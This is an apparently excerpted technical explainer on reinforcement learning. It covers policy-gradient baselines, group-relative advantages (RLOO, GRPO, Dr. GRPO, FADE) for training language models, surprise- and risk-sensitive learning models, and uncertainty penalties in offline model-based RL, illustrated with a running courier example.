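| 0 | +25 | 0 | −10 | +1.25 | 14.3 |
| 22.5 | +13.75 | −11.25 | +1.25 | +1.25 | 8.8 |
| 60 | −5 | −30 | +20 | +1.25 | 20.7 |

The average update is always a quarter of the difference between the roads' average fees, 25 − 20. Individual updates vary much more. With a baseline of 60, every trip earns less than expected, so the courier demotes whichever road they have just taken, even after earning 50. The shortcut still gains on average, because the courier demotes the main road more.

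The proof holds only if the baseline is the same whichever plan the learner picks. Suppose the courier compares each road with that road's own average, 25 for the shortcut and 20 for the main road. Both advantages then average zero, as does the update, and the courier never comes to prefer the better road. A road's own average can help the courier notice that the road has changed, but not choose between roads.

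The plans must also come from the current policy, and in practice they often don't. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes systems in which one program generates a language model's answers and another updates the model. The two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, or the first may be running an older copy of the model. Engineers correct for this by multiplying each update by the answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. If these ratios are exact, the baseline still cancels. But very large ratios make learning erratic, so most systems limit them, and then the baseline no longer cancels.

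Suppose the courier learns from trips made when each road was equally likely, but now takes the shortcut 80% of the time. The ratios are 1.6 for the shortcut and 0.4 for the main road. The baseline's effect is proportional to 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8, which is 0. If the courier limits the ratios to between 0.8 and 1.2, the sum becomes 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.2. Since the rule subtracts the baseline, each extra unit of expected reward pushes the shortcut's logit up by 0.2, whether or not the shortcut is better. A wrong baseline can therefore seriously harm learning. Han and Hu restore the cancellation by centring the weighted gradients as well as the rewards.

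### How much noise the baseline removes

Subtracting an expected reward leaves the average update unchanged, so the reason to do it must be to reduce noise. In the courier's table, a baseline of 22.5 cuts the standard deviation from 14.3 to 8.8. If the shortcut always paid 25 and the main road always paid 20, every trip on either road would raise the shortcut's logit by exactly 1.25 with the baseline. Without it, a shortcut trip would raise the logit by 12.5 and a main-road trip would lower it by 10.

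*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) extends this to any finite number of plans with fixed rewards and a single best plan. If the baseline is the policy's exact average reward, every update after some point raises the best plan's probability. If there is no baseline and at least one other plan has a positive reward, the best plan's probability keeps falling from time to time, however long learning continues. Both learners still end up at the best plan. The guarantee for the exact baseline depends on fixed rewards. The courier's real shortcut sometimes gives a reward of 0, so it will always cause some demotions of the better road.

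However, using the exact expected reward as the baseline can increase the variance of the updates. *ABC* (Pan, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) gives an example with two plans, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. If the policy chooses the good plan with probability $p$, its average reward is also $p$. The variance of a single update is $p(1-p)^3$ with no baseline and $p(1-p)(1-2p)^2$ with $p$ as the baseline, so the baseline increases the variance once $p$ exceeds two thirds.

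The case $p = 0.9$ shows why. With no baseline, choosing the good plan raises its logit by 0.1 and choosing the bad plan changes nothing. With a baseline of 0.9, choosing the good plan raises the logit by only 0.01, while choosing the bad plan, which happens one time in ten, raises it by 0.81. Every update is then in the right direction, but the variance is 64 times as large, and the average update is still 0.09. A baseline of 0.1 would remove the variance, because either choice would raise the logit by exactly 0.09, even though 0.1 is a very poor forecast of the policy's average reward of 0.9. Rare plans produce large gradients, so the baseline that minimizes variance is close to the rare plan's reward.

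Expected reward is more a convenient baseline than an optimal one, but it usually helps. Pan and colleagues found that a learned expectation reduced the variance of the first update by about 30% across three language models with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

### Baselines from a group of answers

A critic for a language model is usually another large language model, which takes a lot of compute to train and can be wrong. The common alternative is to have the model answer the same question several times and use the average reward of those answers as the expected reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, relies heavily on these group baselines.

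REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same question. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a later variant, omits the division. If the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or 0.433.

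| Rule | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each failed answer |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |

RLOO satisfies the condition in the proof because an answer's own reward never enters its baseline. Dr. GRPO includes that reward, so a correct answer slightly raises its own baseline. Han and Hu show that this has the same effect as a slightly lower learning rate, because with $G$ answers, every Dr. GRPO advantage is the RLOO advantage times $(G-1)/G$, here 7/8.

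GRPO's division by the standard deviation distorts how questions are weighted. It multiplies all the advantages within one group of right-or-wrong answers by the same number, but that number varies between questions. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, a question with four correct answers out of eight gets a total promotion of 2, and a question with one correct answer gets 0.875. With the division, the totals are 4 and 2.65. GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight to questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

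When rewards can take more than two values, dividing by the standard deviation can also change the direction of learning. *GradAlign* (2026) proves this with a policy that chooses equally among three plans and compares them in pairs. In a pair with unequal rewards, the division always gives +1 to the better plan and −1 to the other, however large the difference. If the three rewards are 0, 1 and 10, the average is about 3.7, so the true gradient demotes the plan with reward 1. Under the normalised rule, that plan gets +1 when paired with the plan that scores 0 and −1 when paired with the one that scores 10. Both pairings are equally likely, so its logit doesn't move on average.

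If all eight answers fail or all eight are correct, each reward equals the group average, so every advantage is 0 and there is no update. A critic that predicted a reward of 0.25 would have demoted all eight failures, but a group baseline demotes a failure only if another answer to the same question did better. This wastes a lot of work on hard questions, because a model that solves a question one time in ten will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, reduced the waste by testing the model on each question 16 times before training and keeping only the questions it got right between 1 and 15 times.

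Group baselines still seem useful. Pan and colleagues found that plain REINFORCE did worse than Dr. GRPO on mathematics. On a standard set of 500 problems, their smallest model averaged 29.5% with REINFORCE and 47.4% with Dr. GRPO, while their largest scored 75.5% and 80.3%.

The group update can also be justified without assuming that the answers were sampled from the current policy. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from a policy that earns as much reward as possible while staying close to the current one. For that policy, the difference between two answers' rewards determines how much the log-probability of one should rise relative to the other. One gradient step toward meeting this condition for every pair of sampled answers is the group update. In the group with two correct answers, the whole update therefore comes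 from the 12 pairs that contain one correct and one failed answer.

This derivation works for answers from any source, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. Yao and colleagues use a three-action example to show that REINFORCE on fixed data can settle on the wrong action. Suppose the courier can also take a ferry that pays 30, but learns only from an old logbook in which 2% of trips used the ferry and the rest were split evenly between the roads. The average logged fee is 22.65. The ferry's logit rises in proportion to 0.02 × 7.35, or about 0.15, and the shortcut's in proportion to 0.49 × 2.35, or about 1.15, so the courier ends up on the shortcut. With fresh trips, the average would climb toward 25 as the courier used the shortcut more, and the shortcut's advantage would shrink to zero. The ferry would still pay 5 more than expected whenever the courier tried it.

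### Promotion against demotion

In the eight-answer group, the two promotions of 0.75 and the six demotions of 0.25 each total 1.5. Subtracting the group average always makes these totals equal, but an engineer can choose to weight promotions more heavily than demotions, or the reverse.

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, give a common notation for such choices. Let $p$ be the fraction of answers that succeed, $w_S$ the weight on each success and $w_F$ the weight on each failure. The update is then

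$$m_S\,\bar\nabla_S - m_F\,\bar\nabla_F, \qquad m_S = w_S\,p, \qquad m_F = w_F\,(1-p)$$

where $\bar\nabla_S$ and $\bar\nabla_F$ are the average log-probability gradients of the successful and failed answers. The quantities $m_S$ and $m_F$ are the positive and negative gradient mass. For Dr. GRPO both equal $p(1-p)$, or 0.1875 in the group of eight, and for GRPO both equal $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or 0.433. A fixed baseline of $C$ gives $(1-C)p$ and $C(1-p)$, so a baseline of 0 only promotes successes and a baseline of 1 only demotes failures.

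Any pair of weights is equivalent to multiplying the reward by $w_S + w_F$ and then subtracting a baseline, which by the baseline proof doesn't change the average update. So for a single question, with small steps and answers from the current policy, promoting successes and demoting failures move the policy in the same direction on average, and the balance between them changes only the size of the average update.

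The lessons differ greatly from one sample to the next. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, its usual correct answer 30% of the time, and an unusual correct answer 10% of the time, and each answer has its own logit. The table shows how the logit of the unusual correct answer changes when every success or failure has a weight of 1.

| Sampled answer | Only promote successes | Only demote failures |
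|---|---|---|
| Wrong (60%) | 0 | +0.1 |
| Usual correct (30%) | −0.1 | 0 |
| Unusual correct (10%) | +0.9 | 0 |
| Average change | +0.06 | +0.06 |

Promoting the usual correct answer takes probability away from the unusual correct one, which recovers only if the model produces it. With a limited number of samples, its probability may drift toward zero before that happens. Demoting the wrong answer raises the probability of both correct answers a little every time. This is some reason to expect that a bias toward promotion will make a model's answers more alike, even though the averages are the same.

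### What happened when the balance changed

Decugis and colleagues tested the balance on two models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Code World Model (32 billion). They trained on 25,000 competitive programming problems, with a reward of 1 for a correctly formatted answer that passed the tests and 0 otherwise. The 7B model solved about 30% of its training problems at the start. They removed easy problems from the 32B model's training set, so it started out solving about half.

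Their rule AsymGRPO leaves promotion unchanged and divides the demotion of failures by a number $\delta$. The rule is balanced when $\delta$ is 1, favours promotion when it is larger, and favours demotion when it is smaller. In the group of eight, setting $\delta$ to 0.5 keeps each correct answer at +0.75 and moves each failure from −0.25 to −0.5.

Favouring promotion made the policy's entropy collapse. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words or symbols, so after a collapse it keeps writing nearly the same thing. Decugis and colleagues attribute this to correct solutions being much more alike than failures. After removing the pattern common to all the models' internal states during writing, they found that the states for correct answers were about two to four times as correlated with each other as those for failed ones. Repeatedly promoting correct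 answers therefore pushes the policy toward a narrow range of similar answers.

Their mathematical explanation is less convincing than their training runs. They derive a formula in which unequal masses add a drift to the entropy, but as printed the drift has the opposite sign to the one their explanation needs. The baseline proof also implies that a constant shift in the weights shouldn't have an average effect of this kind. Even in the training runs, entropy did not correlate with learning speed or with the chance of solving a problem in 100 attempts, so a fall in entropy isn't necessarily a loss of ability.

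Favouring demotion kept entropy high and produced fast early gains, but it also concentrated more of the change in the model's weights along a single direction. The team subtracted the starting weights from the trained ones and measured the share of the change that lay along that direction, since a large share would mean that training was adjusting one thing over and over. In the final layer of the 7B model, which turns internal states into scores for each possible next token, the share was 78% to 96% for rules that favoured demotion and about 62% for the balanced rule. In the 32B model, the figures were 46% and 2%, respectively.

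Failures vary, so their gradients mostly cancel when the learner adds them together, leaving only what the failures have in common. Here the remainder was a general push against tokens that don't belong in code, such as Chinese, Russian and Thai text. When the team periodically reset the last four layers toward their starting values, the model trained with $\delta = 0.5$ lost most of its gains, while the balanced model benefited. Most of the learning from demotion had apparently happened in those layers.

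The harm done by the narrowing is harder to judge. The table gives results for the 7B model on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 454 programming problems, and AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition that was not in the training data. Pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is correct, and pass@100 is the chance that at least one of 100 answers is correct.

| Training | LiveCodeBench pass@1 | LiveCodeBench pass@100 | AIME 2024 pass@1 |
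|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.2% | 52.2% | 32.6% |
| GRPO | 37.4% | 62.5% | 37.9% |
| AsymGRPO, $\delta = 0.5$ | 35.7% | 60.5% | 43.1% |
| Power $\alpha = 2$ | 40.3% | 66.0% | 41.8% |
| FADE | 40.7% | 68.2% | 44.5% |

Decugis and colleagues conclude that favouring demotion eventually reduces both diversity and performance on unfamiliar mathematics. The programming scores support this, but the difference is only about two points, which is close to the margin of error for pass@1. On AIME 2024, the demotion-heavy model did better than GRPO at pass@1 but was about two points behind at pass@100. The scores come from each run's best stretch of training, so they would not show a later decline. The narrowing of the weights is well documented, but the evidence that it makes a model worse is weak.

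### Adjusting the balance during training

The rules in the last two rows of the table give more weight to hard problems. The Power rule multiplies every advantage by $(1-p)^{\alpha-1}$, which shrinks the updates from problems that the model usually solves. With $\alpha = 1$, it is the balanced rule, and the update is largest for problems solved half the time. With $\alpha = 2$, the update is largest at a solve rate of one third. The model may learn more from harder problems, but it rarely solves them, so the estimates are noisier and fewer problems contribute. In the team's comparisons, rules that focused on solve rates between 0.3 and 0.5 did best.

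FADE, short for Focal Advantage with Dynamic Entropy, changes both settings as training goes on. If $\bar r$ is the average reward of the group, the advantage of a correct answer is

$$A_i = (1-\bar r)^{\alpha-1}\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

and the advantage of a failed answer is the same expression divided by $\delta$. The rule sets $\alpha$ from a running average of the solve rate, $\hat p$, as $3(1-\hat p)/(2\hat p)$, and keeps it between 1 and 3. It sets $\delta$ to 1 plus the current entropy minus a target entropy, and keeps it between 0.3 and 1.

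Early in training, a solve rate of 0.3 gives $\alpha = 3$, and high entropy gives $\delta = 1$. In the group with two correct answers, each success then has an advantage of +0.42 and each failure −0.14. Later, if the solve rate has risen to 0.6 and entropy is 0.5 below its target, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.5, and the advantages become +0.75 and −0.5. The same two-in-eight result now causes much stronger demotion. The method delays this so that balanced updates have time to change the weights in many directions before demotion dominates.

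FADE reached its best pass@1 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed rule on the 7B model and 2,000 steps earlier on the 32B model. Removing the adjustment of $\delta$ led to entropy collapse, and removing the adjustment of $\alpha$ reduced diversity. On the 32B model, FADE did only slightly better than GRPO in programming, scoring 63.1% against 62.0%. One of the team's own fixed rules beat FADE on AIME 2024 with the same model, scoring 70.3% against 64.6%.

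One FADE run also suggests that narrow updates aren't bad in themselves. In the run with the highest entropy target, demotion began to dominate earliest, and 91% of the change in the final layer lay along one direction. That run scored 31.3% pass@1 on AIME 2025, the best of all the 7B models, compared with 28.6% for the run with the middle target and 24.6% for GRPO. The margins of error are around three points, so the ranking isn't firm, but the model with the narrowest update was clearly not the worst. These results all concern single answers with right-or-wrong rewards, and the balance might work differently for agents that act over many turns.

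### Learning from failures alone

The extreme case is to ignore successes and only demote. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, reported that this worked better than standard training on mathematics. Demoting a wrong answer doesn't identify the right one, but a language model already assigns more probability to plausible answers, so for a capable model, some of the candidates that gain probability from a demotion are correct.

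Rahman and colleagues ran their own test on science questions, once with 8 training questions and once with 1,024. They set the baseline to 0, so that only successes caused updates, or to 1, so that only failures did. Both versions reached about the same pass@1 as standard GRPO, as the baseline proof predicts. Their training was strictly on-policy, so limits on the probability ratios were unlikely to disrupt the cancellation.

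The two findings may be compatible. Rahman and colleagues point out that the gains Zhu and colleagues reported were mainly in pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct, and not in pass@1. A rule that preserves unusual correct answers would improve pass@k without making the first answer more reliable. The subjects also differed, and Rahman and colleagues suspect that implementation details may have contributed to the different results. Zhu and colleagues proposed a compromise, W-REINFORCE, which demotes failures at full strength and multiplies the promotion of successes by a chosen factor.

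A method can learn only from failures and still skip some of them. When all eight answers to a question are wrong, a fixed baseline of 1 demotes all of them, while the group average demotes none. If the model can't solve the question, demoting them all only moves probability from one set of wrong answers to another.

### When demotion reaches correct answers

In the example with three answers, each answer had its own logit, so demoting the wrong one could only make the others more likely. Real answers share words and steps, and the same model parameters produce them all. A failed proof may be sound until its last line, and an update that makes it less likely can also make a correct proof with the same opening less likely.

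Suppose a model chooses the right method for a problem 30% of the time and then calculates correctly 80% of the time, for a success rate of 24%. On one attempt, it chooses the right method but miscalculates, and gets an advantage of −0.25. With separate logits for the two choices and a learning rate of 1, the chance of a correct calculation rises to 83%, as it should. But the chance of choosing the right method falls to about 26%, and overall success falls to 22%. Other samples would make up for this on average, because demoting answers that used the wrong method and promoting successful ones both make the right method more likely. A small group may not contain enough of these samples.

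*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) introduces the term lazy likelihood displacement for the general problem, in which the log-probability of a correct answer falls during training or rises by less than a small threshold. This occurred frequently in the paper's experiments with GRPO and related methods. It can happen even while the model improves overall, because REINFORCE is designed to raise the total probability of success, not the probability of every correct answer.

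*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives two conditions that worsen displacement in models that use search tools. The first is that the failed answer's internal representation is similar to a correct answer's. The more they overlap, the more of the demotion carries over to the correct answer. The second is that the failed answer was already improbable. The gradient of a log-probability is larger for unlikely choices, so a rare mistake produces a bigger update than a common one with the same advantage. This seems backwards, since the common mistake loses more reward.

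Training only on successful answers would avoid the problem. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports a comparison of this approach with standard GRPO, in which including failed answers hindered the model from becoming more confident in correct ones. The thesis still argues against discarding failures, because they may help exploration. It proposes weakening the demotion only for the tokens in a failed answer that cause the harm, which a single advantage for the whole plan can't distinguish from the rest.

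## Penalising plans for being unpredictable

With a baseline, the courier's rule promotes the shortcut after a fee of 50, demotes it after a fee of 0, and comes to favour the better road over many trips. Other rules penalise unpredictability, so an erratic plan scores lower than a steady one with the same average return. Psychologists have proposed such a penalty to explain why people make cautious choices. Engineers have added one for several unrelated reasons, some much better than others.

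### Subtracting surprise from the reward

Sumiya and Katahira (2020), in *Surprise Acts as a Reducer of Outcome Value in Human Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that surprise makes any outcome less valuable to the person who receives it, even a good one. They cite experiments in which people briefly tensed their frowning muscles after surprising information, and in which rhesus monkeys were slow to accept food that was better than they expected. Their surprise-sensitive utility model replaces the reward $r$ with

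$$S = r - d\,|r - Q|$$

where $Q$ is the expected reward and $d$ sets how much surprise costs. The learner then moves $Q$ toward $S$ instead of toward $r$. The error it learns from is

$$S - Q = (r - Q) - d\,|r - Q| = \begin{cases}(1-d)(r-Q) & \text{if } r \ge Q\\ (1+d)(r-Q) & \text{if } r < Q\end{cases}$$

This is the Rescorla–Wagner update with good surprises scaled down and bad ones scaled up. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) gives the same formula, with $\kappa$ in place of $d$, for a rule that Mihatsch and Neuneier published in 2002 to make learners cautious about risk.

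Suppose the courier expects 25 from the shortcut, with $d$ at 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1. A fee of 50 counts as 37.5 and raises the expectation by 1.25. A fee of 0 counts as −12.5 and lowers it by 3.75. The expectation therefore drifts down until the two effects balance, which happens when $(1-d)(50-Q) = (1+d)\,Q$, or

$$Q = 25(1-d)$$

The main road always pays 20, so it causes no surprise once the courier has learned its fee, and its score stays at 20. Once $d$ passes 0.2, the shortcut's score falls below 20 and the courier prefers the main road, even though it pays less.

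In this model, a fee of 50 still raises the shortcut's score unless $d$ is above 1, and with $d$ above 1 the model no longer works as a way of learning. Suppose $d$ is 1.2 and a new courier expects nothing from the main road. The first fee of 20 counts as 20 − 24 = −4, so the expectation drops below zero. The next fee of 20 is then an even bigger surprise, and the expectation keeps falling for as long as the road keeps paying. A builder who wants a penalty that heavy has to store both a forecast learned from the raw fees and a score with the penalty subtracted.

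Storing two numbers causes a different problem, because it can penalise a plan for its windfalls. Suppose a coast road pays 20 on nine trips in ten and 120 on the tenth. It averages 30 and never pays less than the main road. With $d$ at 0.6, Sumiya and Katahira's model settles at about 22.7 for this road, still above the main road's 20. In the two-number version, the fee differs from the forecast of 30 by 18 on average, so the score is 30 − 0.6 × 18 = 19.2, and the coast road loses to the main road only because of its windfalls. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* criticises variance as a measure of risk for the same reason, and recommends considering only the low end of the possible returns.

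Penalising variance also makes the ranking depend on the size of the fees. Delétang and colleagues propose a rule whose estimate, for bell-shaped rewards, settles at the average plus $\beta/2$ times the variance, with $\beta$ negative for a cautious learner. If that formula is applied to the courier with $\beta$ at −0.01, the shortcut scores 21.9 and beats the main road's 20. If every fee is doubled, the shortcut scores 37.5 and loses to the main road's 40. Sumiya and Katahira's penalty grows in proportion to the fees, so doubling them would not change which road wins.

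### What the better fit shows

Sumiya and Katahira tested their model on two sets of choices that other researchers had collected. The first, from Niv, Edlund and colleagues' *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain* (2012), covered 16 people who each played 234 trials with five slot machines. The important trials offered a choice between a sure 20 cents and an even chance of 40 cents or nothing. The second set covered 163 people who each made 200 choices among four options. All four paid €250 on average, with standard deviations of €0, €10, €30 and €70. With $d$ at 0.5, the model's score for the most variable option would settle about €30 below the option's average payoff.

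They compared four models: the plain Rescorla–Wagner update, one in which the value of money rises unevenly with the amount, one with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, and their own. Their model fitted best in both data sets. In the 16-person set, they let $d$ range from −1 to 1, and the estimates averaged 2.3 standard deviations above zero, so $d$ was typically positive. Niv and colleagues had earlier found that a model with separate learning rates fitted the same 16 people best.

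Oddly, one of these two models beats the other even though they are nearly the same. Any pair of learning rates is equivalent to an average rate $\alpha$ and a value of $d$. For example, rates of 0.03 for good surprises and 0.57 for bad ones are equivalent to $\alpha = 0.3$ and $d = 0.9$.

The assumptions behind the comparison may be part of the answer. A model scores higher under this method if its fitted settings seemed plausible beforehand. For the model with separate rates, Sumiya and Katahira assumed that each rate was probably near the middle of its range and very unlikely to be close to zero. For their own surprise model, they treated all values of $d$ from −1 to 1 as equally likely. These assumptions make the pair 0.03 and 0.57 about four times as probable in the surprise model as in its rival. That favours the surprise model for people who almost ignore good surprises, and its simulated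 choices were indeed closest to the real ones for the four participants who most often took the sure option.

The models also make different predictions early in learning. Sumiya and Katahira add a temporary boost to the learning rate, which shrinks as a person gains experience with an option. In their surprise model, $d$ scales the boost as well, so the ratio between the two rates stays at 19 to 1. If the rival model adds the same boost to both of its rates, a boost of 0.25 raises them from 0.03 and 0.57 to 0.28 and 0.82, a ratio of about 3 to 1. Testing this difference would help little in determining whether surprise is unpleasant, because it concerns how the boost works.

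So the better fit is decent evidence that people learn more from disappointments than from windfalls, but weak evidence that surprise makes a reward worth less. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure how much people valued an outcome when they received it, as the frowning experiment tried to do. The tests also couldn't have shown a good surprise lowering an option's score, because the fits did not allow $d$ above 1. The sure and risky options had the same average, so neither experiment tested whether people would accept a lower average for a steadier reward, as the courier does by giving up 5 a trip for a steady fee.

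In a rival account, surprise changes only the speed of learning. Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of surprise on reinforcement learning in younger and older adults*, found that a model of this kind matched people's choices best, and that older adults gave surprising outcomes more weight than younger adults did. Their model sets the learning rate from the size of the current error and ignores its sign. Both of the shortcut's fees are 25 away from its average, so a courier who learned this way would learn equally from each, and the shortcut's score would stay at 25.

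### Demoting rules that predict badly

Erratic rewards are sometimes a sign that a rule is too crude. A learning classifier system keeps a population of if-then rules, such as "if it is raining, take the main road", and breeds new rules from the fittest. Early systems measured a rule's fitness by the reward it earned. *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* argues that the great weakness of these early systems was the strong overgeneral rule, which is right in some situations and wrong in others but earns enough reward overall to beat rules that are always right.

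Suppose the shortcut is blocked on wet days and clear on dry ones, and half of all days are wet. The rule "always take the shortcut" earns 25 on average and "if wet, take the main road" earns 20. On wet days, a system that chooses the rule with the higher average reward takes the shortcut and earns nothing.

The XCS classifier system measures fitness by accuracy instead. *Learning classifier systems with memory condition to solve non-Markov problems* (2012) gives the formula for a rule's accuracy:

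$$\text{accuracy} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \varepsilon < \varepsilon_0\\ a\,(\varepsilon/\varepsilon_0)^{-\nu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the rule's estimated prediction error, $\varepsilon_0$ is an error small enough to ignore, and $a$ and $\nu$ set how steeply accuracy falls once the error exceeds $\varepsilon_0$. The system then divides each rule's accuracy by the total accuracy of all the rules that proposed the same action, and moves the rule's fitness toward that share.

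Let $\varepsilon_0 = 5$, $a = 0.1$ and $\nu = 2$. "Always take the shortcut" predicts 25 and is always off by 25, so its accuracy is 0.004. "If dry, take the shortcut" predicts 50 and is always right, so its accuracy is 1. *Pittsburgh Learning Classifier Systems for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that XCS averages the rules' predictions, weighted by fitness, and picks the action with the highest average. Once each rule's fitness reflects its accuracy, the shortcut's weighted prediction is 49.9 on a dry day. On a wet day it is close to 0, so the courier takes the main road. The courier now averages 35 a trip.

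The rule "if wet, take the shortcut" survives in XCS because it correctly predicts a fee of 0. XCS demotes rules that predict inaccurately, and avoids bad actions by comparing predicted rewards. This also protects the shortcut if the blockages are random. All the rules for the shortcut are then about equally inaccurate, so they share the fitness and their combined prediction stays near 25. Accuracy-based fitness therefore looks like a much safer way to use unpredictability than subtracting it from the fee.

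### Penalties for missing data

An offline learner has a fixed set of past records and can't try anything new. This is common in medicine and driving, where trial and error is dangerous. One approach is to train a model of the environment on the records, then train the policy inside that model. The model will be wrong about situations that the records barely cover. Training the policy for high reward tends to exploit those errors, and no new data will correct them.

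Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, deal with this by changing the reward in the simulation to

$$\tilde r = r - \lambda u$$

where $u$ estimates how wrong the model may be about the action's consequences and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. They prove that if $u$ is never smaller than the model's true error and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's penalised return in the simulation is never higher than its return in the real world. A policy that scores well in the penalised simulation must then do at least as well outside it.

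The guarantee requires a large penalty. One version of the proof sets $\lambda$ to $\gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. If that is 50 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, $\lambda$ is 450, and an error bound of only 0.1 takes 45 off the reward for a single step. Engineers usually tune $\lambda$ instead and estimate $u$ from an ensemble, a handful of models trained on the same records, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the programs they run.

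How a method turns the ensemble into a penalty matters a lot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says the penalty typically measures disagreement among the models, which reflects a lack of data rather than randomness in the world. But *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) describes MOPO's measure as the largest standard deviation that any of the models predicts, and a model can predict a large standard deviation because the outcome is random. Suppose the records contain a thousand shortcut trips, and every model forecasts an average fee of 25 with a standard deviation of 25. The disagreement is close to 0, so a penalty on disagreement barely penalises the shortcut, while a penalty on predicted standard deviation penalises it by 25 however many more trips the courier logs.

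The measures can also differ in which uncertainty they capture. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts MOPO, which penalises uncertainty about the next situation, with the later method MOBILE, which penalises uncertainty about the next situation's value. If the courier can't tell which of two lanes a road will lead to, but both lead to the same fee, only MOPO's rule calls for a penalty. However, MOBILE estimates its penalty by random sampling, and according to the paper, noisy penalties cause problems in training.

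A learner that can still collect data should usually favour uncertain plans instead of penalising them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that online learners raise their estimates where they are uncertain, to encourage visits that will reduce the uncertainty, and that offline learners lower theirs because they can't make such visits. Suppose a courier's records give the main road an estimated value of 20, give or take 1, and the ferry 30, give or take 15. An online courier compares the top of each range, 21 and 45, and tries the ferry, while an offline courier compares the bottom, 19 and 15, and stays on the main road.

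The offline courier may be giving up a good ferry, but its possible loss is limited. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that this loss depends only on the uncertainty about the best option, so bad data on the other options do not increase it. Here the loss is at most twice the ferry's margin, or 30, provided the true averages lie within the ranges.

The penalty can make the learner too cautious. The chemotherapy paper reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert-level performance even when the records include an expert's decisions. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) uses two slot machines to show the problem. One pays out half the time, and the records contain nothing about the other. The ensemble's disagreement is about ten times as large for the unseen machine, so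 with a big enough penalty the learner always plays the familiar one, even if the other would pay out every time.

Their alternative uses no penalty and trains the policy across many models that fit the records. The policy learns to try the unseen machine briefly and then stick with whichever machine is better. It did slightly worse than the cautious learner when the unseen machine was worse, because of the trial plays, and much better when the unseen machine was better. Their full method, NEUBAY, roughly matched the leading cautious methods across 33 datasets and achieved the best results to date on 7. It did best where the recorded behaviour was poor. However, it relies on being able to adjust after deployment, which may be hard to accept when the trial plays involve patients.

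NEUBAY still uses the ensemble's disagreement, but only to decide when to stop a simulated run. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines penalties with early stopping. It applies a penalty proportional to uncertainty where the model is considered reliable, and stops the run when the policy leaves that region. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) still uses the plain penalty, adapting MOPO for training real robots.

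### Rewarding surprise, or its absence

Some agents have no task reward and learn only from surprise. SMiRL, a surprise-minimising agent that Berseth and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps a running estimate of how often it meets each situation. Its reward is $\log p$, where $p$ is the estimated probability of the situation it has just entered. If it has spent 90% of its time in one room, its reward is −0.15 bits for staying there and −3.3 bits for going to a room with a probability of 0.1.

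Penalising unpredictability can produce useful behaviour when the world is disorderly. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained such agents in a game where butterflies move at random. The agents learned to catch the butterflies without being rewarded for catches, because a caught butterfly can't turn up in unexpected places.

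Curiosity bonuses reward surprise instead of penalising it. They help when rewards are so rare that an agent exploring at random never finds one and has nothing to learn from. Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add to the ordinary reward a bonus of $-\eta \log P(s' \mid s,a)$, where $P$ is the probability that the agent's learned model gave to the next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the bonus. They tested it on five simulated control tasks with rare rewards, where the median score without a bonus was always zero. The surprise bonus did well on all five, although a random bonus could also solve one of them.

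### The noisy screen

A curious agent, which earns a bonus for surprise, can get stuck in front of a screen that shows random pictures. If there are eight equally likely pictures, each one carries 3 bits of surprise, even after ten thousand viewings. The bonus never runs out, so the agent may keep watching and ignore the task. A surprise-minimising agent has the opposite incentive and will turn away from the screen if it can.

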